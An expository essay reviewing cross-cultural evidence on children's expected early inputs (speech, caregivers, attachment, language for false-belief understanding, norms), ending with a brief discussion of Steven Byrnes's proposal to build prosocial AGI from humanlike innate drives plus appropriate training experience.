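Psychologists have measured speech to young children far more carefully than any other candidate component of the expectable environment. Studies in North America and Europe link larger amounts of it to larger vocabularies. Anthropologists had long described societies in which adults hardly talk to babies, but they rarely measured how much adults said to them.

Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, measured how much speech young children hear in a farming community in the highlands of southern Mexico. Ten children aged two months to three years wore small audio recorders at home for 9 to 11 hours, with no researcher present. Each minute of recording took about 50 minutes to transcribe, so the team relied mainly on randomly selected clips. On average, people spoke to the child for 3.63 minutes per hour,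 or a little over half an hour in a ten-hour day. The child could also hear 21.05 minutes per hour of speech directed to other people.

The Tseltal children nevertheless reached the early milestones of speech at roughly the ages found in Western studies. Babbling with clear syllables became common between 6 and 12 months. All six children aged 13 months or more used recognisable words, and all five aged 14 months or more combined them. These are coarse measures from ten children, and they would not detect a difference in vocabulary size.

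Some estimates are lower still. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, used records from six villages of the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia. Anthropologists had recorded what each person present was doing every half hour. Children under four received less than a minute of one-to-one talk per daylight hour, but the observers could enter only one listener, so talk to a group of children did not count. Other estimates for Tsimane children run up to 4.8 minutes an hour. Estimates depend heavily on which speech is counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population using long-form audio*, found that the total amount of speech around Tsimane children quadrupled if they counted overlapping and background sounds as well as near, clear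 speech.

Casillas and colleagues put the Tseltal rate at about a third of the North American one, but that comparison has not held up well. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (2024), applied nearly the same method to 69 children under three in five groups.

| Language the children were learning | Speech to the child, minutes per hour | Speech to adults, minutes per hour |
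|---|---|---|
| North American English | 3.49 | 8.06 |
| British English | 3.69 | 4.38 |
| Argentinian Spanish | 4.77 | 10.83 |
| Tseltal (Mexico) | 3.54 | 11.08 |
| Yélî Dnye (Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea) | 3.13 | 19.87 |

The earlier North American figure came from a study that classified utterances by whether they sounded like talk to a child, so it could include talk to a sibling. Researchers also often leave out naps, which raises the hourly rate. Bunce and colleagues call their findings of no difference preliminary, since each collection of recordings covered only nine or ten children, and individual North American children ranged from 0 to about 10 minutes per hour.

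Parents' ideas about babies seem to affect these totals less than one might expect. Adults on Rossel Island treat infants as conversational partners and Tseltal adults mostly do not, yet the children hear similar amounts. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early language experience in a Papuan community*, point to the organisation of everyday life as the other likely influence, which includes how many people are around. An average of six other talkers were present in the Rossel Island clips, compared with fewer than two in the North American ones.

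Other evidence still suggests that infants in cities are spoken to more than infants in rural communities. Cristia (2022), in *A systematic review suggests marked differences in the prevalence of infant-directed vocalization*, combined 29 reports on 1,314 infants. Outside North America, somebody was vocalising to the infant in 12.6 per cent of observations in cities and 3.6 per cent in rural communities. An earlier study by Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow found a much larger gap, with one-year-olds hearing 605 utterances per hour addressed to them in Chicago and 55 in a Yucatec Mayan village. However, that study used one-hour home videos, and parents may talk to a child more when they know somebody is filming. The true gap is probably much smaller than elevenfold.

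*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) has the largest dataset, with more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 12 countries. It cannot show whether adults in some societies talk to children more than adults in others do, because the software counted adult vocalisations near the child but could not tell whom the adults were addressing, and the team did not compare populations. For every additional 100 adult vocalisations per hour, children produced 27 more of their own. Talkative adults may encourage children to talk, talkative children may draw out adults, or shared genes may make both talkative.

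### Learning words from other people's conversations

Casillas and colleagues doubted that children who hear little speech meant for them learn by listening to everyone else. The Tseltal children heard less of other people's talk as they got older, several people often spoke at once, and a child within earshot may not be listening. The researchers thought it more likely that children learn from short bursts of speech directed to them. In the liveliest exchanges of the day, people spoke to the child at a rate of 13.28 minutes per hour, and many of these exchanges were part of routines that a child could learn to predict.

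Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found more direct evidence for listening in. They tested 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in front of two pictures, such as a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, which named one of the pictures. For all eight pairs of nouns, infants on average looked longer at a picture when their mother named it than when she named the other. The effect was about as large as in American infants of similar ages.

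The infants might have learned these nouns from the few words people addressed to them. A second experiment therefore used greetings that Tseltal adults use with each other according to sex and age, but never with babies. Infants tended to look at the right face, such as an old woman's instead of a young man's. In the more conservative analysis, 11 of 15 did so, and the average fell just short of statistical significance. Another analysis found a clear effect, but it probably overstates the certainty of the result because it counted each fiftieth of a second of looking time as a data point.

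This looks hard to reconcile with Kuhl's finding that nine-month-olds learned no Mandarin consonants from a DVD. But a baby on its mother's back hears live people at close range, feels her move and can often see what she is attending to. Foushee and Srinivasan also suggest that infants adapt to their circumstances, so babies whose parents constantly direct their attention may learn to ignore the conversations around them.

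Casillas stresses in *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics) that speech to the child still matters. In the Yucatec village, the variety of words that people addressed to children at 24 months predicted their vocabulary at 35 months. That fits the view that vocabulary lies near the experience-dependent end of the range.

### Who looks after the baby

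In the 1980s Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn studied childcare among the Efe, foragers in the Ituri forest of central Africa. Three-week-old Efe babies spent about 39 per cent of their time in contact with people other than their mothers, and 18-week-olds about 60 per cent. An average of about 14 people looked after each baby in those months, and women other than the mother sometimes nursed it.

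More recently, Nikhil Chaudhary, Gul Deniz Salali and Annie Swanepoel observed 18 infants and toddlers among the Mbendjele BaYaka, foragers in the Republic of Congo. The children received roughly nine hours of close care or physical contact a day. Most had more than ten caregivers, and some had more than twenty. Someone, often not the mother, responded to almost every bout of crying, usually in under half a minute.

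BaYaka camps hold 20 to 80 people, many of them not close relatives, according to *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*. *Girls in early childhood increase food returns of nursing women during subsistence* suggests that nursing mothers bring back more food when young girls mind infants on foraging trips. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* contrasts humans, who share infant care, with other great apes, whose mothers are extremely possessive of their newborns.

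Mothers are still central in most places. Among the Tsimane, they provide 80 per cent of direct care in the first six months. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* compared the !Xun of southern Africa, whose childcare anthropologists had called "mother-centered", with the Baka of central Africa, whose childcare they had called "cooperative". In both groups, mothers held their infants a great deal, and much less as the children grew. Present-day foragers have their own histories, so they are only a rough guide to how humans lived when these needs evolved. Even so, babies who thrive with a dozen caregivers are evidence that babies do not need all their care to come from one person.

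The share of speech that children receive from other children also varies. Other children supplied about 65 per cent of the speech addressed to Yucatec one-year-olds, compared with 1 per cent in Chicago. But in the Tseltal recordings, adults supplied about 80 per cent. In *Beyond adult speech*, Bulgarelli (2026) argues that theories of language development have neglected what children hear from one another.

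### Watching and being taught

The anthropologist David Lancy has reviewed ethnographies from many societies and concludes that deliberate teaching is rare in most of them. Children learn to farm, cook or look after babies by watching, playing at the task and then helping. Adults often think it pointless to instruct a small child who will pick the skill up anyway. In the Tseltal village, likewise, adults seldom name things for infants or quiz them, and they encourage children to pay attention to what is going on. By age five, most children there do daily chores and help to care for younger siblings.

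Whether teaching is rare depends on what counts as teaching. Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette filmed Aka foragers in central Africa and saw parents briefly show one-year-olds how to use tools, for example by guiding the child's hand. Adults there also teach older children how to care for infants. Lancy's claim holds for lessons, where an adult sets time aside to instruct, but demonstrations lasting a few seconds may be very widespread. Ethnographers could easily have missed them if they weren't looking for them.

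### Scarr's argument that ordinary parents are good enough

If children develop normally under such varied conditions, differences between ordinary families may matter little. The psychologist Sandra Scarr argued for this in a 1992 article based on her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development. She took up Hartmann's phrase "average expectable environment" and held that any home within the normal range for the species, which excludes violent, abusive or neglectful homes, gives children what they need. Within that range, she thought, children differ mainly because their genes differ, and because those genes affect which experiences they seek out and how people treat them. Part of her evidence came from an adoption study she had run with Richard Weinberg, in which unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family had IQ scores no more alike by late adolescence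 than those of strangers.

Diana Baumrind, who studied parenting styles, replied to Scarr in 1993 that the average expectable environment is not good enough. Scarr had not said where the normal range ends, and a home typical of its society may still serve children badly. In Baumrind's own studies, adolescents did best when their parents combined warmth with firm demands. She also worried that parents who believed they had little influence would try less hard. Scarr answered that such studies followed parents raising their biological children, so shared genes could explain the results.

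Jacquelyne Faye Jackson's reply, also from 1993, concerned Black American children. She argued that the twin and adoption studies had seldom measured children's environments directly and provided little evidence about families facing poverty and discrimination, so Scarr's theory could discourage programmes that would help them. Scarr's earlier work with Weinberg supports part of this objection. Black and mixed-race children adopted by well-off white families in Minnesota scored about 106 on IQ tests at around age seven, well above the average for Black children in the region. Moving between two environments, both presumably within the species' normal range, had changed their scores.

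The dispute is partly about which outcomes need explaining. Scarr's thesis is plausible for abilities that nearly every child acquires, such as talking, though much less so for IQ or school results, which depend on what a particular society teaches and tests. Humphreys and King (2025), in *Measuring early experiences*, agree with Baumrind that variation within the normal range affects development, but they also warn that researchers often mistake genetic influences for environmental ones. Bergelson and colleagues cite research that avoids this problem by studying adopted children aged one to six, who had larger vocabularies if their adoptive mothers used longer sentences or more varied words.

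### Attachment theory outside the West

Attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed from the 1950s, holds that infants everywhere form strong bonds with the people who care for them, and that prompt and fitting responses make these bonds secure. The psychologist Heidi Keller, who has studied Nso farming families in Cameroon, argues that the theory describes the Western middle class. She says it assumes a small household where an adult follows the child's lead, one to one, with a lot of talk and eye contact. Nso mothers value a calm baby whom many people can look after, and many Nso one-year-olds show little emotion when a stranger approaches. Researchers who apply Western scales there may judge ordinary, competent families deficient.

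Defenders reply that the theory never required a Western household. Ainsworth did her first field study of attachment in Ugandan villages, where several people might care for a baby, and Bowlby allowed for more than one attachment figure. Judi Mesman and colleagues argue that sensitivity means noticing a baby's signals and responding to them well, which a caregiver can do without looking at the baby's face, by nursing it or shifting it on her back. In 1988 Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg pooled nearly 2,000 Strange Situation results from eight countries and found that attachment patterns varied about one and a half times as much within countries as between them. But none of the eight was in Africa or Latin America, so their analysis does not address Keller's point about farming villages.

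Keller is right to criticize the methods and the picture of a mother and baby alone together. The criticism doesn't refute the claim that babies need people who respond to them, but the claim has to be stated more loosely, which makes it harder to test. The BaYaka observations support it, since many people looked after each child and somebody nearly always came when the child cried. Tseltal caregivers, however, seldom respond to babbling. If a response is an expected input, the best candidate is a response to distress or hunger rather than a conversation.

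### Which inputs are nearly universal

The evidence is strongest for a language in use around the child. Children in every recorded group had one, although who used it and how much was addressed to the child varied. Deaf children who lack an accessible language suffer lasting harm. Children everywhere also appear to have some stable caregivers, but the detailed counts come from a few small studies, which do not show how many caregivers are too many or how often caregivers can change without harm. Responsive partners are probably universal too, though researchers have timed responses to crying in very few societies.

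The case for counting other children as part of the expectable environment is weaker. They surround most infants in large households, but many first-born children in small Western families see few other children before nursery and develop normally, so any need for them may arise only later in childhood. The evidence is thinnest for norms that other people enforce. Ethnographers describe adults correcting children almost everywhere, and much of what Tseltal adults say to infants is brief commands such as "don't cry", but these descriptions lack the hourly counts that exist for speech.

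Efe and BaYaka children do well without one mother providing nearly all their care, so that arrangement is not part of the expectable environment. Lessons are not part of it either, unless a few seconds of demonstration counts as a lesson. Children also don't need large amounts of speech addressed to them to produce their first words, though it probably increases their vocabulary. The evidence that they don't need face-to-face play is weaker. Tseltal infants spend most of the day on their mothers' backs, but Kichwa babies in Ecuador, whose parents also often carry them that way, reacted strongly when a woman playing with them face to face went still. Nobody has shown that babies anywhere grow up with no such play, so the field studies show only that babies don't need a lot of it.

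## Which social and moral capacities depend on expected input

An input that nearly every child receives may still be one that children could do without. A social or moral capacity relies on expected input, in the sense that sight relies on patterned light, if the evidence meets five conditions:

- Universality: nearly all young members of the species receive the input.
- Preparation: the young are ready for the input before it arrives, for instance because they seek it out or because their brains have grown surplus synapses.
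- Specific harm: those who miss the input lose this capacity in particular, and do not just do worse at everything.
- Timing: the same input does less good when it comes late.
- Role: we can say whether the input decides that the capacity appears, or only which form it takes.

Whether an input counts as expected depends partly on its role in development, so a child who grows up without a language has missed an expected input, but a child who hears Hindi instead of English has not.

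### Attachment to particular people

A child with a selective attachment seeks out particular people when hurt or frightened. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, note that infants normally form such attachments by seven to nine months and fail to do so only under extreme neglect. It is therefore easy to show that selective attachment is universal, and infants' readiness to cling, cry and follow is a sign that they are prepared to form it.

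Evidence of preparation inside the brain is weaker. Bock, Rether and colleagues (2014), in *Perinatal programming of emotional brain circuits*, argue that the circuits behind emotion are experience-expectant, but concede that the mechanisms are poorly understood. Some of their evidence comes from degus, South American rodents whose pups attach to both parents. When experimenters repeatedly separated pups from their parents in the first three weeks, the pups ended up with more dendritic spines in part of the frontal cortex. Perhaps the brain pruned too few spines because it lacked the contact it needed. But an hour's separation also sharply raises a pup's stress hormones, which could explain the result equally well.

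The best evidence on harm and timing comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Nelson, Zeanah and Fox. Beginning in 2001, they recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from all six of the city's institutions for young children, excluding 51 others with serious medical conditions. The children had spent about 90% of their lives in institutions, where one caregiver typically looked after twelve children.

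Before the trial began, Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, compared 95 of these children with 50 who lived with their own parents. Each child went through the Strange Situation with their mother or, in the institutions, with the caregiver staff thought the child liked best. Raters who did not know where a child lived scored the child's attachment behaviour from 1 (none) to 5 (a clear pattern of any kind). All 50 children from families scored 5. Only 3 of the 95 from institutions did, and 9 showed no attachment behaviour. The standard categories would have hidden much of this gap, because 18 of the institution children were classified as "secure" but 14 of those 18 scored 3 or lower.

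Among children in institutions, those whose caregivers responded better to them had more fully formed attachments, even after Zeanah and colleagues controlled for cognitive level and amount of interaction. Quality of care made no such difference among children in families. This fits the idea that attachment needs a minimum of responsive care that nearly any family provides, but the children in families all had the top attachment score, so their scores could not have varied with care.

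The team then drew names from a hat and assigned 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the team recruited 56 foster families and employed social workers to support them. The children assigned to foster care moved at an average age of about 23 months, ranging from nearly 7 months to 33. The researchers kept nobody in an institution for the study's sake, and most of the usual-care group eventually went to families too. The analysis still compared children by their original assignment, so it probably understates the benefit of leaving.

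McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues (2012), in *Attachment security as a mechanism linking foster care placement to improved mental health outcomes*, report how many children were securely attached at 42 months.

| | Assigned to foster care | Assigned to usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 19 of 30 | 4 of 33 |
| Boys | 12 of 34 | 6 of 29 |

The effect on girls was large. The difference among boys could be chance, although boys in foster care scored higher on a finer scale of security. McLaughlin and colleagues could not explain why boys gained less, since the sexes had started out alike and observers saw no difference in the care they received. Girls in foster care also had fewer anxiety and depressive disorders at 54 months (4 of 30, against 14 of 29), which McLaughlin and colleagues attribute to their secure attachments. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that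 foster care helped, because the researchers randomly assigned children to families rather than to secure attachments, and a family provides much else that might prevent anxiety.

Children who had been withdrawn and unresponsive to caregivers improved until, as a group, they were indistinguishable from children who had never lived in an institution. Children who approached strangers as readily as caregivers improved less. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that several studies found this overfriendliness persists after children join families, while a more recent one found that it tends to fade. The foster care group had an IQ advantage of about nine points in early adulthood. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that they also coped better with everyday life, and that better caregiving accounted for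 the difference. Foster care did little for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or for most executive functions, the skills of planning and self-control.

The harm in the trial was partly specific, since institutions badly damaged children's attachments but left their processing of faces and emotional expressions largely intact. However, McLaughlin, Sheridan and Nelson (2017), in *Neglect as a Violation of Species-Expectant Experience*, point out that institutions withhold cognitive, sensory, motor and linguistic experience as well as social contact. The best reason to think that missing care damaged attachment is the link between responsive caregivers and attachment inside the institutions.

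### How late is too late for attachment

Nelson and colleagues estimate that the sensitive period for secure attachment closes at 24 months, because children who joined foster families before that age did better. They estimate 15 months for language and 12 months for rocking and other repetitive movements. But the team did not randomize the age at placement. Nearly all the children had entered institutions soon after birth, so those who left later had also been deprived for longer, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that these two effects are hard to separate in studies of institutions. Some effects of age also faded. Children placed before 24 months had higher IQs at four and a half, but not at eight or twelve. By adolescence, staying with the same foster family mattered more than age at placement.

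The English and Romanian Adoptees study suggests an earlier threshold. It followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, and that problems rose abruptly beyond that point. This is compatible with the Bucharest trial, which could not have detected a threshold that early because no child in it joined a foster family before six months. However, adoption was not random, and families may have chosen healthier babies.

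Some studies find that age at placement makes no difference to attachment. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review, notes that in most of these studies the children's ages spanned less than two years, which made an effect hard to detect. Late help can still work. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood improved more by young adulthood, even after accounting for how long they had been deprived. Attachment therefore seems to have a sensitive period rather than a critical one. Care determines whether a child forms selective attachments, and the quality of that care influences whether they are secure.

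### Missing care and harmful care

Researchers disagree about how to describe what goes wrong for children in institutions. In *Early Adversity and Critical Periods*, Nelson and Gabard-Durnam (2020) define adversity as a violation of the expectable environment, in which something the child needs is absent or atypical. Adversity in this sense is different from stress, because a child who hears very little language may not feel stressed, and an exam is stressful without being adverse. The paper argues that violations during a critical period have lasting effects because the molecular brakes that later protect normal wiring protect faulty wiring just as well.

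This account depends on knowing what a child's brain expects, which is hard to establish. Willem Frankenhuis and Dorsa Amir reviewed evidence from history, anthropology and primatology in 2022 and concluded that, over human evolution, children faced more violence, hunger and neglect than is typical in industrial societies, though this varied widely between times and places. If so, a safe and nurturing childhood may be good for children even if their brains did not evolve to rely on it. The objection is weaker against the Bucharest findings, because an infant with no regular caregiver would seldom have survived.

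In *Beyond Cumulative Risk*, McLaughlin and Sheridan (2016) think that deprivation, the absence of expected input, and threat, the experience or risk of harm, affect children through different kinds of learning. Many studies just count adversities, so a child who has suffered physical abuse, sexual abuse and domestic violence gets the same score as one who has suffered poverty, neglect and a mother's depression. McLaughlin and Sheridan cite experiments in which children who had experienced violence were as fearful of a safe signal as of one paired with a threat, a pattern that deprived children did not show. Unlike other children, those in institutions did not respond faster for larger rewards, and they had weaker language and executive functions.

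Few children experience only deprivation or only threat. Sheridan and McLaughlin (2014) acknowledge that institutional care involves both, since the lack of an attachment figure can also threaten an infant's survival. Counting adversities also predicts some distant outcomes, such as psychiatric disorders in adulthood, about as well as measuring deprivation and threat separately. Still, the distinction is essential for judging specific harms. If an abused child shows little sympathy for others, the violence may have taught the child fear or hostility, so the behaviour is poor evidence that sympathy depends on an input the child missed.

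### Understanding that others can be wrong

In the standard test of false-belief understanding, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. Children have to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Most hearing children give the right answer, the basket, by about age five. Younger children tend to say the box, where the marble really is.

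Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a false-belief test to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13, and only about a third passed. But a child who learned a first language late might fail just because they did not understand the question. To address this, Brenda Schick and colleagues included tests that needed very little language in a 2007 study of 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Deaf children of hearing parents were behind on both these tests and the more verbal ones, whether they signed or spoke English. Deaf children of deaf parents, who had signed from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, so deafness itself is not the cause of the delay.

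The harm is fairly specific. In another study by Peterson and Siegal, late-signing deaf children were better at working out what an outdated photograph would show than what a person with an outdated belief would think, although the two problems have the same logic.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas asked whether social experience could eventually make up for limited language. They gave a picture test of false-belief understanding, which needed little language, to adults from the first cohort of Nicaraguan signers and adolescents from the second. The adults had years more social experience but used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they mostly failed. The adolescents did much better. Two years later, some of the adults had learned more mental-state signs, and those adults had also improved on the test. The home signers who have trouble with false beliefs fit the same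 pattern.

Fewer than twenty people took part in the Nicaraguan study, and the adults may have improved because they had seen the test before. If the improvement is real, though, people can acquire this understanding in their twenties, unlike much of the grammar that late learners of a first language never master. That counts against a strong effect of timing and suggests that the useful part of the input is talk about minds. Schick and colleagues found that vocabulary and the grammar of sentences such as "she thinks that it's in the basket" each independently predicted success.

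The main objection to the idea that children need language to understand false beliefs is that infants may already understand them. Since 2005, several laboratories have reported that babies in their second year look in ways that suggest they anticipate a mistaken person's actions. If they do, language might only help children use or express an understanding they already have. But several attempts to replicate the eye-tracking experiments with toddlers have failed. One Swedish study also found that hearing toddlers showed this anticipation but deaf toddlers of hearing parents did not. If this result holds up, it would mean that conversation matters very early.

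### Judging who is good, and caring who is hurt

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that babies judge others before they can talk. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies have this preference before anyone could have taught it, moral evaluation would meet the condition of preparation unusually well.

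Later studies had mixed results. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian estimated that about two thirds of infants choose the helpful character. A group in New Zealand found that the babies might simply have liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill, which it did only when helped.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test, with Hamlin among the researchers. Its 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and could use the data from 567. The results, published in 2025, showed that 49 per cent chose the helper, which is no better than chance. When the object on the hill was not a character, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either.

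The multi-laboratory replication is strong evidence that the hill experiment does not reveal a preference in most infants. Other versions, in which a puppet helps to open a box or returns a ball, may still provide evidence of one. The laboratories used a recording so that every baby saw the same thing, whereas babies in the original study watched figures moving in front of them. Babies sometimes learn less from a screen, as in Kuhl's study of Mandarin, but they respond to many other things on screens, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2025 Hamlin and others also reported that five-day-old babies looked longer at helping than at hindering. Looking longer is not the same as approving, but a reliable preference at five days would make it less plausible that the capacity needs social input.

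Nobody has tested whether babies who lack some input fail to prefer helpers, and it is unclear what that input would be. There is better evidence about concern for other people. In 1985 Mary Main and Carol George observed toddlers from poor families in day care and found that none of the ten abused toddlers showed concern when another child was upset. Some became frightened or angry, or hit the crying child. The groups were tiny, and the study is evidence about threat rather than deprivation.

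Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt and of concern for others' feelings, in the children of the Bucharest trial at about age twelve. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits on average than children who had not. Foster care reduced the traits in boys but made no clear difference in girls, the opposite of the pattern for secure attachment. Among the boys, caregivers' responsiveness to distress explained the benefit better than their warmth did. Because children were randomly assigned to foster care, this is the best available evidence that concern for others depends partly on early care. However, it is a single result from half of a modest sample, and nothing in the trial suggests that children in institutions lacked concern for others altogether.

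### Learning what people here think is right

Children everywhere grow up among people who follow and enforce norms, so researchers cannot compare them with children who don't. They can instead study when children begin to behave like the adults around them. Bailey House and colleagues did this in 2013 with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including city-dwellers in Los Angeles, Aka foragers in central Africa and Himba herders in Namibia. In one task, a child could take two food rewards and leave another child none, or take one and give the other child one. Young children chose similarly across societies, but from middle childhood their choices diverged, moving towards those of adults in their own society. When children could share without giving up a reward, sharing increased with age in all six societies, and the societies differed much less.

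A second study by House and colleagues, published in 2020, tested a possible cause in eight societies. Before choosing whether to share, some children heard an adult say that giving was right and others heard that keeping was right. Children became more responsive to such statements as they grew up, at a similar pace in every society, and this happened around the age when sharing began to differ between societies. The adults' behaviour matched what people in their society judged to be correct. House and colleagues concluded that children share a psychology for responding to norms, and that the norms they encounter produce the differences between societies.

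Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) found a similar mixture in pairs of children from seven societies. By middle childhood, children in all seven turned down a division of sweets that gave them less than their partner. Older children in only three of the societies also turned down a division that gave them more.

Children seem prepared to learn norms. Three-year-olds who have learned a made-up game protest when a puppet plays it wrongly. In an experiment by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds who saw an adult do something deliberately just once treated it as the way it ought to be done. The evidence on timing is much weaker. Benjamin Cheung and colleagues surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver and found that identification with Canada grew with years of residence only among those who had arrived young. But identifying with a country is different from following its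 norms, and adults who move abroad do learn new ones. The norms a child follows depend on input, but no one knows whether a child who met no norms would develop a sense of them.

### Rules about harm and rules about custom

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that children learn moral rules, such as not hitting, differently from conventional ones, such as what to wear to school. Researchers test the distinction by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in a country with no rule against it. Children as young as three or four tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but that breaking a dress rule would be fine. Turiel's explanation is that children work out moral rules from what they see happen to victims. When one child hits another, the victim cries, but nothing comparable happens when someone wears pyjamas to class. On this view, the expected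 input is other people's reactions to harm, which any child with companions will see.

Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged the claim that the distinction between moral and conventional rules is universal. In the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, they found that people regarded many matters of food, dress and ritual as moral and binding on everyone. For example, many thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people there agreed with Americans that harm is wrong, but believed that such an act would harm the father's soul. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, particularly poorer ones, still said that the person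 should be stopped or punished. The link between morality and harm therefore seems to vary with class and culture.

In the one relevant study of children whose early care was poor, Judith Smetana and colleagues (1984) interviewed preschool children who had been abused, children who had been neglected, and others from similar backgrounds. All three groups distinguished moral from conventional offences. The maltreated children differed mainly in which wrongs they thought most universal. Abused children stressed causing distress and neglected children stressed unfair sharing, perhaps because their own experience had made those wrongs more vivid. The children still had families and companions, so they had not missed the input that Turiel has in mind, but the study does not support the idea that children need ordinary good care to draw the distinction.

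### Narvaez's evolved nest

Darcia Narvaez, a psychologist who studies moral development, makes the much broader claim that humans evolved to raise children in a "nest" that includes a calm birth, several years of breastfeeding, nearly constant touch, prompt responses to the baby's needs, several affectionate caregivers, free play and a supportive community. She argues that children who lack it grow up more easily threatened, and that their morality tends towards protecting themselves instead of engaging with others. In her surveys, adults who remember more of these practices report better mental health and more concern for other people's points of view, and parents who provide more of them describe their young children as more empathetic and self-controlled.

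These links could easily have other causes, such as shared genes. Humphreys and King warn that memories of childhood partly reflect how people feel about it now, and that such memories predict people's own ratings of their lives better than they predict objective measures. Contented adults may just remember their childhoods as happier than they were.

The nest also combines several practices, which may not matter equally. Researchers have tested breastfeeding best. Michael Kramer and colleagues randomly chose hospitals and clinics in Belarus to promote it, in a trial with about 17,000 mothers and babies. Mothers in the promotion group breastfed for longer, but parents and teachers rated their children's behavior no better at six and a half. The trial mostly affected feeding in the first year, so it does not test the several years of breastfeeding that Narvaez recommends. The evidence for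 prompt responses to distress is better because of the findings on boys in Bucharest.

Narvaez bases much of her picture of the nest on forager childcare, which varies between groups, and Frankenhuis and Amir's review suggests that past childhoods were often harsher than she assumes. Many people who slept alone and drank from bottles as babies grow up considerate. Narvaez can answer that the nest affects how fully people develop morally, not whether they do. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to say what result would count against her claim, especially since nobody has shown that the practices matter more at one age than another.

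### How strong the evidence is

The grades below concern the evidence that a capacity relies on an expected input. They do not rate the evidence that the capacity exists.

| Capacity | Candidate input | What the input seems to decide | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attachment | A few stable, responsive caregivers | Whether it appears, and how secure it is | Institutions withhold much else, and age at placement goes with length of deprivation | Strong |
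| Understanding false beliefs | A shared language, including talk about minds | When it appears, and perhaps whether it does | Some adults seem to acquire it late | Mixed |
| Preferring helpers in infancy | None identified | Unknown | The best-known result failed to replicate | Weak |
| Concern for others | Caregivers who respond to distress | How strong it is | One trial, with a benefit only in boys | Mixed |
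| Following local norms | People who follow and enforce norms | Which norms a child follows | No children without norms to compare | Mixed |
| Separating moral from conventional rules | Seeing how victims react | Perhaps which acts count as moral | Nobody has studied children who lacked the input | Weak |
| Moral character in general | Narvaez's "nest" of care | Perhaps how fully it develops | Surveys and a bundle of practices | Weak |

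## The argument about an AI given humanlike drives

Some AI safety researchers hope to make an advanced AI kind in roughly the way people become kind. They would identify the innate drives behind human sympathy and conscience, install them in a brain-like AGI (a hypothetical general AI that learns by algorithms similar to the brain's), and expect something like human values to develop. But children also have caregivers who respond to them, and an AI might not.

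### Drives plus life experience

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the proposal furthest. He starts from the fact that people do sometimes turn out compassionate and honest, so some combination of drives and upbringing must be able to produce those traits. He expresses the idea as a formula, which he admits is a little too simple:

*appropriate innate social drives + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values*

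Life experience here means everything the AI learns from, which researchers usually call its training data or training environment.

The formula reflects the theory of the brain in Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). One part of the brain, which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and learns throughout life. Another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives, which the genes specify. The second part trains the first by sending it rewards, much as programmers train some AI systems with a reward function, a piece of code that scores what the system does. A brain-like AGI would need a reward function too, and Byrnes would base it on human social drives, leaving out undesirable ones such as bloodlust and a craving for status.

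Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AI given humanlike drives would be safe. The easy one is that the AI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever we know about people also applies to it. The hard one requires us to understand how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which no textbook yet explains, and then to design an AI that will end up with the traits we want. Byrnes thinks only the hard argument is available, because the AI is unlikely to grow up in a human body and community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to reconstruct human drives completely. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain, and Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness even among people.

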